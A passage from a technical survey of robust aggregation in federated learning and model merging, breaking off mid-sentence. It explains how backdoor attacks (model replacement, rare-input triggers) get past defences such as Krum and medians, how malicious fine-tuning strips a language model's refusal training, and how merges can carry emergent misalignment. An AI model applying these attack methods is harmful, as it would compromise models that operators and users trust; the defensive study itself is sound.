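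Yue and colleagues also make the test harder by withholding the number of deviants and their method from the server. Deviants may then split into groups that use different attacks in the same round, send decoys, or switch methods between rounds. Each existing defence failed in at least one case. Many are described as needing no knowledge of the attack but still rely on an assumption about it. A length limit, for example, relies on harmful updates being long.

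These results are consistent with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues. The choice of rule matters a great deal when a fifth or more of participants are deviant, but hardly at all when only a tenth of a percent are, because nearly any limit on their influence is then enough.

### When the server cannot see the updates

Privacy protections may prevent an operator from using the aggregation rule it wants. Updates can reveal the data behind them, sometimes well enough for an attacker to reconstruct training examples. Secure aggregation, the protocol that RFA was designed for, prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server. But the server then can't compare updates, as Krum requires, or even check their lengths.

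Adding random noise to each update before sending it also protects privacy, but it makes honest updates differ more. A robust rule's error can grow with the variance of honest updates, so the noise can let deviant participants distort the aggregate more.

The alternative is to run the robust rule itself under encryption or a similar protocol. Egger and Bitar (2025) write in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that earlier combinations of this kind work only when participants have similar data.

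*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes an approximate coordinate-wise median without revealing anyone's values. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which participants split their inputs into random-looking pieces and calculate with them. The system finds the median by counting to avoid sorting.

In the running example, the first parameter's values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10. Suppose everyone knows that the median lies between −16 and 16. The participants first count how many values are at most 0. None are, so the median is above 0. They then count how many are at most 8. Five of the seven are, a majority, so the median is at most 8. Each count halves the remaining range, and after eight counts it runs from 1 to 1.125, which contains the true median of 1.1.

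A participant's answer to each question must be 0 or 1, and the protocol replaces anything else with 0. A deviant participant can therefore change each count by at most one, however extreme the value it sends. To protect privacy, the system adds a little random noise to each count but leaves the honest updates unchanged. The noise doesn't grow with the number of participants, so it matters less in a large group.

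GISKARD has no central server. Participants form a tree of small committees, so each communicates with only a few others. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants and found that the busiest participant sent and received almost 1,000 times less data than in the closest competing system. However, GISKARD tolerates fewer deviants, which must make up less than a quarter of the participants instead of less than half. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts. The result is still a coordinate-wise median, so it shares that rule's weakness when honest participants have very different data.

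Without a server, participants must also agree on the merged vector, just as Lamport and colleagues' generals had to agree on a plan. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard solution guarantees a result among the honest vectors, but to withstand even one deviant it needs more participants than the model has parameters. They propose a less demanding method that approximates the geometric median.

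### Screening in open training runs

These problems are hardest when language models are trained over the open internet, because participants take many local steps and nobody vets them. The 0.01% estimate does not apply here, because it assumes that an operator blocks fake accounts.

For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues used rescaled updates and a validator instead of a median or Krum. Even with rescaling, a fifth of the participants can stall training when honest updates partly cancel each other out. An open run also has no fixed limit on how many participants one person controls.

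Most of the protection therefore has to come from the validator, which tests updates on small batches of data. The lower bound on κ doesn't apply to such tests, so the validator could in principle reject harmful updates even if they were a majority. The tests also suit long local training. They measure an update's effect on the model instead of its distance from other updates, so an honest copy that has drifted in an unusual but useful direction can pass.

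The validator tests only some of the updates, so a deviant participant may get several into the average before it is caught. Excluding it afterwards achieves little if it can return under a new name. Small batches also give noisy results, so a slightly harmful update is hard to tell from a slightly helpful one.

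## Hidden behaviour in a model whose parameters look normal

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. A validator's tests and the convergence theorems for robust rules cannot rule out a backdoor, because both concern only average loss. If one input in 10,000 triggers the backdoor, a test on 10,000 images will show about one extra error.

Robust rules keep the merged parameters near the honest average, but two models with nearly the same parameters can behave very differently on some inputs. Suppose a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if it is positive. In ordinary inputs x₂ lies between −1 and 1, but in one rare kind it is 50. The median in the running example of seven updates was off by 0.1 in each coordinate. An error of that size in w₂ shifts an ordinary input's score by at most 0.1 and a rare input's score by 5.

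Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove a version of this for neural networks. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small, deliberate change causes a network to misclassify. Suppose a change of size ε would do this to each of k rare inputs. Then a change to the parameters of a single layer, of size at most

ε√k / ρ,

makes the network misclassify the same inputs unmodified, while its output on all the ordinary data stays exactly the same. Here ρ measures how distinct the inputs are from each other at that layer. The theorem needs a layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, ordinary and rare together, which few networks have. It therefore explains how a backdoor can be small without showing that every real network has room for one.

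### Model replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early attack, which needs only one participant when the server aggregates updates with a plain mean. Late in training the honest updates almost cancel, so one sufficiently enlarged update can replace the shared model with a model of the attacker's choice. That model does its main task as well as before but also contains a backdoor.

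"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" tests its attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor made it label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a next-word predictor, and the backdoor made it finish a sentence chosen by the attacker with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

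When the server selected one attacker in a single round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on the main task was unaffected. Each image backdoor was tested on altered copies of only three held-out pictures. The effect faded as honest participants kept training, but even a weak sentence backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

With eight attackers among 80,000 participants, the word predictor's backdoor worked 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered that share, 0.01%, the highest plausible for attackers who choose their updates directly. The server drew 100 participants per round, so it would pick one of the eight about once in 100 rounds. An attacker who only tampered with training data needed far more participants. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

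Robust rules can be very effective against enlarged updates. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested attackers who enlarged their updates and took part in only one round. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 99.4% of the time under the plain mean, 75.8% under Krum, 49.8% under the median, 0.8% under the trimmed mean and 0% under a limit on update length. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to the enlarged updates lying close to each other. On handwritten characters, all four defences kept the rate below 1%.

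The protection can make the model less accurate. In a test without attackers, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that replacing the mean with a median lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

### Backdoors tied to rare inputs

An attacker can avoid sending an unusually large update by choosing a behaviour that honest training rarely corrects. Wang and colleagues tied their backdoors to inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that appear in almost no participant's data. One backdoor made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another made a digit classifier label the 7s in old Swedish church records as 1s. Other backdoors affected people in traditional Cretan costume, tweets about a Greek film director and sentences about Athens.

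The five tasks had between 200 and 80,000 participants, of whom 0.5% to 1% were attackers. Wang and colleagues used three of the tasks to test two kinds of attacker against five defences: a length limit, a length limit with noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA (the geometric-median method). Attackers who controlled their own training and kept their updates small got past all five defences. Attackers who only changed their data got past the length limit and RFA, but Krum stopped them. Multi-Krum stopped them on images but not on tweets.

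Their results are curves over many rounds, whereas Dao and colleagues give single figures for the same kind of attack, though with a much larger share of attackers (10%). Over 300 rounds, the attackers trained on false labels whenever the server selected them. The table shows how often the backdoor worked over the last 30 rounds. A "fixed pattern" is a small patch of pixels the attacker adds to an image.

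| Rule | CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | CIFAR-10, rare inputs | FEMNIST, fixed pattern | FEMNIST, rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
| Length limit | 48.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% |

On rare inputs, only Krum on CIFAR-10 clearly improved on the plain mean, and the backdoor still worked a third of the time. Dao and colleagues call Krum reliable against repeated attacks, but their FEMNIST result for rare inputs contradicts this. Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the direction of suspect changes, did better. With it, the rare-input backdoor's success rate was 0% on FEMNIST and 2.8% on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 rate reached 100% at some point in the run.

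Other studies also found that Krum works well against fixed patterns. Mitra and colleagues found that it cut a backdoor's success about fifteenfold in their aircraft-engine model with four participants. The ordinary error measures looked almost normal under every rule. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), with 20 participants, only Krum and the paper's own method stopped a backdoor on CIFAR-10. Krum probably works in these cases because learning an artificial pattern moves an update further from the honest ones than learning a rare but natural input does.

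Krum can also exclude the honest participants whose data would remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of these participants. In another test, one honest participant had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of a different airline's planes. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected this participant, and the shared model was poor at recognising those planes.

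### Limits on size, with added noise

A server can limit the length of each update and add a little random noise to the merged result to try to blur whatever an attacker has put in. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, and honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s.

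With one attacker among the 30 participants in every round, limiting the length of updates to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. In most rounds 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but combining it with added noise weakened the attack without much loss of accuracy.

These results come with no formal guarantee, and the defences worked less well on other data. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment on Reddit comments, where three backdoors still worked about 60% to 70% of the time under a limit on update length. Adding noise lowered two of them from 62% and 60% to 57% and 55%. On tweets, the backdoor worked 43% of the time under the limit and 35% with added noise.

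Much stronger noise can give differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one participant's data can affect the result. In one of the same paper's tests, such noise lowered a backdoor's success from 14% to 10% but reduced accuracy on the main task to 67%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a similar trade-off for word prediction. Their attack still worked for some sentences when attackers made up 5% of a round's 1,000 participants, and the settings that stopped it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

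### Certified bounds

With certification, the server proves that the model's prediction on a given input would have been the same without the attackers, as long as the attack stays within a stated limit.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) gives a guarantee that holds up to a certain number of malicious participants. The server trains 500 models, each on a random group of ten participants, and classifies each input by a vote across the models. If 20 of 1,000 participants are malicious, a group of ten avoids all of them with probability of about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The attackers can therefore control only about 18% of the votes, whatever they send. Switching all of those votes from the winner to the runner-up would shrink the gap by about 37 percentage points, so any larger lead is safe.

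On MNIST, this method certified that 88% of test images would be classified correctly despite 20 malicious participants. The figure is a lower bound, so actual accuracy under attack may be higher. The method requires 500 training runs, which would be impractical for a model like Covenant-72B. Each model also learns from only ten participants, so rare data reach few of the models that vote.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) needs only one training run. In each round, the server limits the length of the merged model's whole parameter vector and adds noise. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input. The certificate holds if the attackers' changes to their training examples are smaller than a computed radius.

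For identical attackers, that radius is inversely proportional to their number and to the factor by which they enlarge their updates. To use the certificate, an operator therefore has to assume limits on both, while the vote among 500 models needs only a limit on the number of attackers. The theorem also assumes that all the attackers act in the same round and that the loss is convex. Xie and colleagues tested it only on logistic regression, so the certificate is still a research direction for neural networks. In their tests, adding more noise certified robustness to larger backdoors but lowered accuracy.

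### Testing the merged model

The server can also test the merged model's behaviour instead of inspecting the updates. Xie and colleagues mention an earlier method that adds such a validation step to every round. This works if the operator knows what behaviour to look for. A test set with Southwest planes would expose the backdoor that labels them as trucks, but an operator has no particular reason to include them.

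Testing a network on every possible input is not practical. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network agrees with a correct reference on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. They also argue that a backdoor can occupy too small a region for gradient-based searches to find. For example, a network might misbehave only on images whose average brightness is above three quarters of the maximum. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image is random, the chance of this is below one in 10⁴². (The paper sets the threshold at one half, but half of all random images exceed that, so the argument needs a higher threshold.) A tester who tried a white image would find this backdoor at once, so the example mainly shows that a blind search is almost certain to fail.

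### Weakening a language model's safety training

All the models in Dao and colleagues' benchmark had fewer than 20 million parameters. Studies of large language models have looked at a different kind of damage, in which participants who fine-tune a model together can undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), malicious participants trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This lowered the shared model's safety rate by up to 70%. Six existing defences, including the median and Krum-type selection, raised that rate by at most four percentage points.

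*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Participants fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When 20% of participants were malicious, a safety score based on patterns in the model's answers fell from 90.8 to 60.8, and a stricter score from an AI judge fell from 75.8 to 20.8. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.7 to 3.2, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would have seen an improvement.

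The next table gives the pattern-based safety scores, and 30% of participants were malicious in every row except the first. In each column, the honest participants used a different set of chat data.

| Aggregation | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, nobody malicious | 90.8 | 84.8 |
| Plain mean | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Trained detector, three versions | 84.4–91.9 | 79.4–82.1 |

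Robust aggregation hardly helped. Multi-Krum gained eight points on one dataset and lost three on the other, and the trimmed mean was slightly worse than the plain mean on both.

Ye and colleagues argue that malicious updates are hard to tell apart from honest ones because both teach the model nearly the same thing, which is to answer in detail without refusing. Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier can tell them apart using changes in the model's first layer. Both findings can hold because Krum compares unlabelled updates by distance, while the classifier learns from labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before federated training begins. The classifier may therefore miss an attack unlike its examples, or one by participants who know how it works. One version of the detector also lowered the helpfulness score on WildChat from 4.0 to 3.0.

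Ye and colleagues repair the merged model without trying to find the attackers. The server fine-tunes it on safe answers generated by a language model, which raised the safety rate by up to 69 points. This repair is possible because the model complies with harmful requests in general, so testing easily reveals the damage. A model with a backdoor that removed refusals only after a secret phrase would pass the same test, and the repair might not remove the backdoor.

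The two sets of experiments also assume different proportions of attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed one malicious participant in 10,000 to plant a backdoor in a small word predictor, while Tao and colleagues studied language models with at least one in five. A group of five organisations would reach that proportion with one dishonest member, but the result does not show what a handful of attackers could do among thousands of participants.

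## Whether strongly diverged copies can dominate a merge

Unusual data or a larger step size is enough to move a copy far from the others during ordinary training, with no attacker involved. Whether such copies dominate the merged model depends on how many there are, how much weight each one has, and whether they have moved in the same direction.

### One copy far from the rest

A single diverged copy can dominate a plain mean because its effect grows in proportion to its distance from the other copies, but its effect on a median stops growing once it has passed them.

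The same problem arises when developers merge finished models. They take several models that different people have fine-tuned from one base model, usually for different tasks, and combine the parameters without further training. Each model's difference from the base, called its task vector, serves as its update, so the merge amounts to federated averaging with a single, very long round.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, merged eight image classifiers after training one of them with ten times the usual learning rate (step size), which made its task vector five to seven times as long. They repeated this with each of the eight models in turn. Under task arithmetic, which scales the task vectors by chosen factors and adds them, average accuracy over the eight tasks fell from 70.4% to 63.6%.

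They explain this by the geometry of task vectors, which are roughly at right angles for different tasks. If one of two such vectors is seven times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the longer vector and 0.14 with the shorter one. The merged model then behaves much like the model that moved furthest.

### Voting by size

Accuracy fell further, from 74.0% to 59.1%, under a popular merging rule called TIES. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe it in three steps:

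1. In each task vector, keep the largest values (the top 20% in their standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values that have this sign.

The second step chooses each parameter's sign by adding the models' changes, so larger changes have more influence. If six models change a parameter by +0.1 and a seventh changes it by −1.0, and all seven values survive the first step, the total is −0.4. The chosen sign is negative, so the third step discards the six small values and returns −1.0. The plain mean would be −0.06 and the median +0.1. With only two models, the version of the rule in *SimMerge* (2026) resolves a sign conflict by keeping the full value of the change with the larger magnitude.

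Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to combine skills, not to resist deviants. They found that a model performs about as well when it keeps only the largest 20% of its changes, so they assumed that large changes reflect valuable learning. Robust rules are based on the opposite assumption, that large changes are a sign of trouble. TIES is therefore a poor choice when one copy may have drifted, but it works well for merging well-behaved image classifiers, where it reached 72.4% accuracy compared with 65.8% for plain averaging.

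Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the longest task vector before the merge. Shrinking alone can ruin the model, so they briefly train it to reproduce its original outputs on unlabelled data. This brought TIES back to 73.1%. The method suits a model whose only problem is its scale, but the retraining would also copy any unwanted behaviour that appears on that data.

A developer can also check after merging whether one source model dominates the result. *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) compares the merged model's internal features with those of each source model on 128 unlabelled images per task, and uses the average difference to choose merging settings. The individual differences for each source model would show whether the merged model resembles one much more than the others.

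Very large distances can also produce a merge that resembles none of its sources. When two models come from the same base, the features of their parameter average are often close to the average of their features. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, bound the gap between the two by

½ × a(1 − a) × H × ‖δ‖²,

where a is the mixing weight, δ is the difference between the two models' parameters, and H limits how sharply the features curve along the way. Doubling the distance can quadruple the gap. McMahan and colleagues' two digit networks with different random starts were probably an extreme case of this, since their average was simply a bad network.

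### One bad model among good ones

A model can pass on bad behaviour even without an unusually large change. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular methods for merging language models and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. They address this by including safety data when choosing how to merge.

How much bad behaviour survives a merge depends on the kind of behaviour. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used adapters (small sets of added parameters) that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Training on such narrow material also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment.

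Zhou and Rodolà mixed the medical adapters with a harmless one. When the harmless adapter had a quarter of the weight, the broad misalignment fell to 51% of its original level in one model family and 30% in the other. With equal weights, about 1% remained, so behaviour can evidently fade much faster than the contribution of the parameters that cause it.

The bad medical advice lasted longer than the broad misalignment. In one of the models, with 40% of the weight on the harmless adapter, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. A developer who asked the merged model only general questions could conclude that the problem was gone. These tests scaled the harmless adapter to the same length as the harmful one, so they don't show what an enlarged harmful adapter would do.

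Backdoors are another risk. Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who contributes one model to a merge and sees neither the other models nor the merging process. The merge includes the backdoor's part of that model's task vector, so the backdoor can keep working in the merged model. Earlier defences tried to subtract that part, but this also removed useful parameters. Zhu and colleagues instead train an extra model to resist features that resemble a backdoor's, then blend it into the merged model. This method requires some clean data.

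Checking each contribution separately isn't enough either. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its sources did.

### A minority that drifts together

Several copies that drift in the same direction are harder to handle, even when they are outnumbered. Suppose three of seven copies have drifted to (10, −10) and the other four send (1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.8), (0.8, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.1).

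An operator who wants to withstand three deviants sets f = 3. Krum then scores each update by its distance to its n − f − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. Each drifted copy has two neighbours at distance zero, so it scores 0 and Krum returns (10, −10). Multi-Krum with m = 4 selects all three drifted copies and one other update, and returns their average, (7.75, −7.25).

Krum's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires n ≥ 2f + 3, or at least nine participants when f = 3. Setting f too low, at 2, would have worked better here. Krum would then use three neighbours, so each drifted copy's score would include an honest update about 14 away, and Krum would return (1.0, 1.0). The newer version of Krum, which counts one more neighbour, gives the same result with f = 3.

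Krum scores each copy only by how close it is to its nearest neighbours, so drifted copies don't have to be identical for one to be selected. The lowest score among the four others is 0.10, so a drifted copy would also be selected if its two nearest neighbours were close enough to give it a lower score.

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are both (1.2, 0.8). Each coordinate is the honest value closest to the drifters' values. This point is less than 0.3 from the average of the four honest updates. Three drifters out of seven can therefore push a median to the edge of the honest range but no further.

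### Why drift is often correlated

Several copies can drift the same way without collusion if they share a source of error, such as a faulty software release, a mislabelled data source, or a flawed training procedure.

The chance that most copies drift depends heavily on whether they drift independently. Suppose each of seven copies has a 10% chance of drifting. If they drift independently, the chance that at least four do is about 0.3%. If a single common cause makes either all of them drift or none, the chance is 10%. Adding more copies greatly reduces the first figure but does not change the second.

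Zhou and Rodolà's experiments include an example of correlated drift in language models. A medical and a financial adapter both became broadly misaligned, although they were trained on different data without coordination. At every mixing weight tried, merging the two retained 83% to 96% of the weighted average of their separate levels of broad misalignment. At equal weights, the figures were 95% and 92%, compared with about 1% after merging with a harmless adapter.

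Averaging dilutes a trait that only one model has but keeps traits the models share. The experiment covers only the extreme case in which every model in the merge has the flaw, so it doesn't measure how much of the flaw would remain if, say, three of seven models had it.

### A majority that drifts together

If a fourth copy drifts to (10, −10), four of the seven copies are there and only three remain near their original values, at (1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). The median becomes (10, −10). The plain mean is (6.1, −5.3), which is also bad but much closer to the three copies that stayed. Once most copies have drifted, a robust rule preserves the drifted value and discards the copies that could have corrected it.

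Recovery is harder in the next round because the three copies that had not diverged lose their old parameters and start from the drifted ones. Unless training on their own data moves them back, nothing in the system still represents the earlier model.

*Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) describes a method for merging hospitals' models that detect congenital heart disease in fetal ultrasound videos. The method finds the geometric median of the models and gives each model a weight of exp(−λ × its distance from that median). With λ = 1, a model at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 5 gets 0.007, so a lone outlier has almost no influence. But if most of the models have drifted in the same direction, the median moves with them and the remaining models get the tiny weights.

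*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) describes a case in which the server knows only that at least 20% of the updates are honest. Deviants can then arrange their updates so that all the updates form about five similar clusters, one of them honest. A rule that uses only the update vectors has no basis for identifying the honest cluster, so it can't reliably keep deviants from dominating the merge. The server could produce a short list of candidates, one for each cluster, but it needs outside information to choose between them. A few clean examples are enough, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

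The majority of copies may also have moved together because they learned something the rest missed, in which case the server should follow them. The median treats this case the same as one where the majority is wrong.

### One participant with more than half the weight

A single copy can also hold a majority of the weight by itself if the server weights participants by how much data they have. Malkani studied this with eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets already divided among real institutions: heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer survival (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). Every institution and every pair of institutions took a turn as the attacker. The study comprises 54,214 training runs.

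In the skin dataset, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so it has more than half of the total weight when updates are weighted by image count. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights until it reaches half of the total. It always reaches half at the largest centre's value, however far that value is from the others. The weighted geometric median is also always the largest centre's update, because that centre's pull of 0.534 exceeds the other five centres' combined pull of at most 0.466.

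With no attacker, the other five centres had almost no influence under either of these rules. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under the weighted mean. None of the five gained more than 0.7 percentage points by staying in the collaboration.

When the dominant centre attacks, the model also loses that centre's honest data. Malkani separated the two effects with leave-out controls. Each attacked run was matched with a control run that left out the attacker, while the other hospitals trained on the same batches in the same order. The difference between the normal run and the control is the effect of losing the data, and the difference between the control and the attacked run is the damage from the attack.

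The table gives both in percentage points of accuracy on skin lesions, with each lesion type counting equally. The damage is an average over several attacks.

| Rule | Data loss, unweighted | Attack damage, unweighted | Data loss, weighted | Attack damage, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.6 | 8.5 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 7.7 | 3.3 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
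| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 3.0 |

Without weights, the four robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because of the missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack, so the total drop alone could be mistaken for a failure of the rules. With weights, the median, the geometric median and centred clipping lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack, and the weighted median did no better than random guessing.

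The weighted trimmed mean did well because it first discards the highest and lowest values by counting participants, and only then weights the rest. Malkani recommends this order to anyone who wants to use data shares, and advises against putting weights into the robust step.

A participant can do extra damage well before it reaches half of the weight. The largest region in the breast cancer dataset holds only 28.6% of the training patients, but weighting raised the damage from its attacks under the geometric median from 6.9 to 14.5 points.

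A participant can also become dominant unexpectedly. In the heart dataset, the largest hospital holds 40.9% of the data and the second largest holds 35.4%. If the largest drops out, the second holds 59.9% of the remaining data and controls a weighted median. Participants might also lie about how much data they have, which Malkani did not test. The smallest skin centre has 351 images, but it would control the weighted median if it claimed 18,300.

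### Whom the unweighted rules discount

Leaving the weights out protects against a dominant participant, but it doesn't give everyone equal influence. In Malkani's runs without attackers, the medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave the least influence to whichever institutions sent the most distant updates. In the heart dataset, that was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had 30 training patients and received between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence.

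In the other two datasets, the larger centres tended to send more distant updates. On the skin lesion dataset, the geometric median cut the largest centre's influence to 43% of an equal share and raised the smallest centre's to roughly 160%. The smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% under the plain mean to 91.3%, but overall accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

Krum produced a more extreme result on the breast cancer data, where it chose the smallest region, Canada (40 training patients), 4.4 times as often as it would have if it chose every region equally often. It scored 69.0 at ranking patients by risk, compared with 82.0 for the plain mean.

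Malkani trained only linear models, partly on image features from a fixed network, so the exact figures may not carry over to large neural networks. A centre with more than half the weight would still dominate there, because that follows from how a weighted median works.

### A trusted dataset instead of a majority

A server can avoid relying on a majority if it has a reference that it trusts. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FLTrust*, the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset. In each round it trains on this data exactly as a participant would and obtains its own update Δ₀. It then gives participant i the trust score

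TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two updates. An update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's gets a score of zero. The server rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them, using the scores as weights:

merged update = [TS₁ × (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δ₁‖) Δ₁ + … + TSₙ × (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δₙ‖) Δₙ] / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ)

The server's own update sets the direction and length but does not enter the average.

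In the example with four drifted copies out of seven, suppose the server's update is (0.9, 1.1). The drifted copies point slightly more than 90 degrees away from it, so their scores are zero. The result is (0.99, 0.99), although the honest copies are a minority. If the server's update is (1.1, 0.9) instead, each drifted copy gets a score of about 0.1 and the result is (1.00, 0.75). That is still far better than the median's (10, −10), but a small error in the reference can give drifted copies some weight in the result.

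Cao and colleagues used root datasets of 100 examples. With 20 of 100 participants malicious, FLTrust misclassified at most 20% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16% for the plain mean without an attack. The median misclassified up to 82%. On MNIST, they report that FLTrust worked with up to 90% of participants malicious. Under an attack they designed against FLTrust, it kept its accuracy across six datasets with roughly 40% to 60% of participants malicious. In all these tests, participants took only one local step per round, so copies had little time to drift between merges.

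Training only on the server's root dataset gave an error of 21% on MNIST, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues also state a convergence theorem for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients", assuming a bowl-shaped loss and data from a single source. The theorem can't hold for every number of malicious clients. If all seven copies sent (10, −10) and the server's update was (1.1, 0.9), each would get a low score, but dividing by the sum of the scores would cancel this out, and the merged update would be about (1, −1). Participants that keep sending updates almost at right angles to the correct one can keep the model moving sideways indefinitely.

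### What the reference has to provide

FLTrust's robustness depends on its root dataset. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with root datasets that contained too many examples of one class. A representative root dataset would have 10% of its examples in that class. The table gives error rates with no attack and under their attack on FLTrust, with 20% of participants malicious.

| Share of root data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
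|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias did little harm, but a strong one ruined the model even without an attacker. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may also fail if someone poisons the root dataset. An insider who could do that would effectively be in the position of the dominant hospital in Malkani's study. Cao and colleagues answer that a company can have employees label 100 examples at little cost. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, but much less so for a language model whose behaviour 100 examples could not represent.

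Another condition, which Zhao and Wan identify, is that the attacker must not know the clean data. Suppose the clean data give an estimate of 1.1 and the honest updates are near 1.0. Deviants who know this can send values near 1.2. If each group has half of the updates, both are equally far from the estimate, so the clean data can't help the server choose between them. The server then can't do better than use the clean data alone.

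Even without this attack, earlier trusted-data rules have weak guarantees for large models. Their guaranteed error is of order √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N the number of clean examples. This is hardly better than training on the clean data alone. Zhao and Wan reduce the dependence on d by having the server filter the updates, then average the remaining ones in directions where they agree. The server relies on the clean data only in the few directions where the remaining updates are widely spread.

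Other methods test an update's effect on the loss rather than its direction. In *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026), the server applies each update to the model separately and measures how much the loss falls on a small trial dataset. Updates that raise this loss have no effect in that round. The others get weights that depend on how much they lower the loss and how much the same participants' updates lowered it in earlier rounds.

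The proof for Bant needs only one honest participant in each round, as long as the honest participants' data are similar. Training can be slower by a factor of the total number of participants divided by the number of honest ones, so with one honest participant in 100 it could take 100 times as long. Two errors remain however long training runs. One comes from differences between the honest participants' data, and the other is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the trial dataset.

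Molodtsov and colleagues object that several earlier methods need a server dataset that represents all participants. Collecting one could defeat the purpose of federated learning. Bant treats the server as one honest participant with its own data. But updates from a hospital with unusual patients may not lower the loss on the server's data, and Bant then gives them no weight.

The server can also correct distant updates instead of rejecting them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, pull each update Δᵢ towards a reference r:

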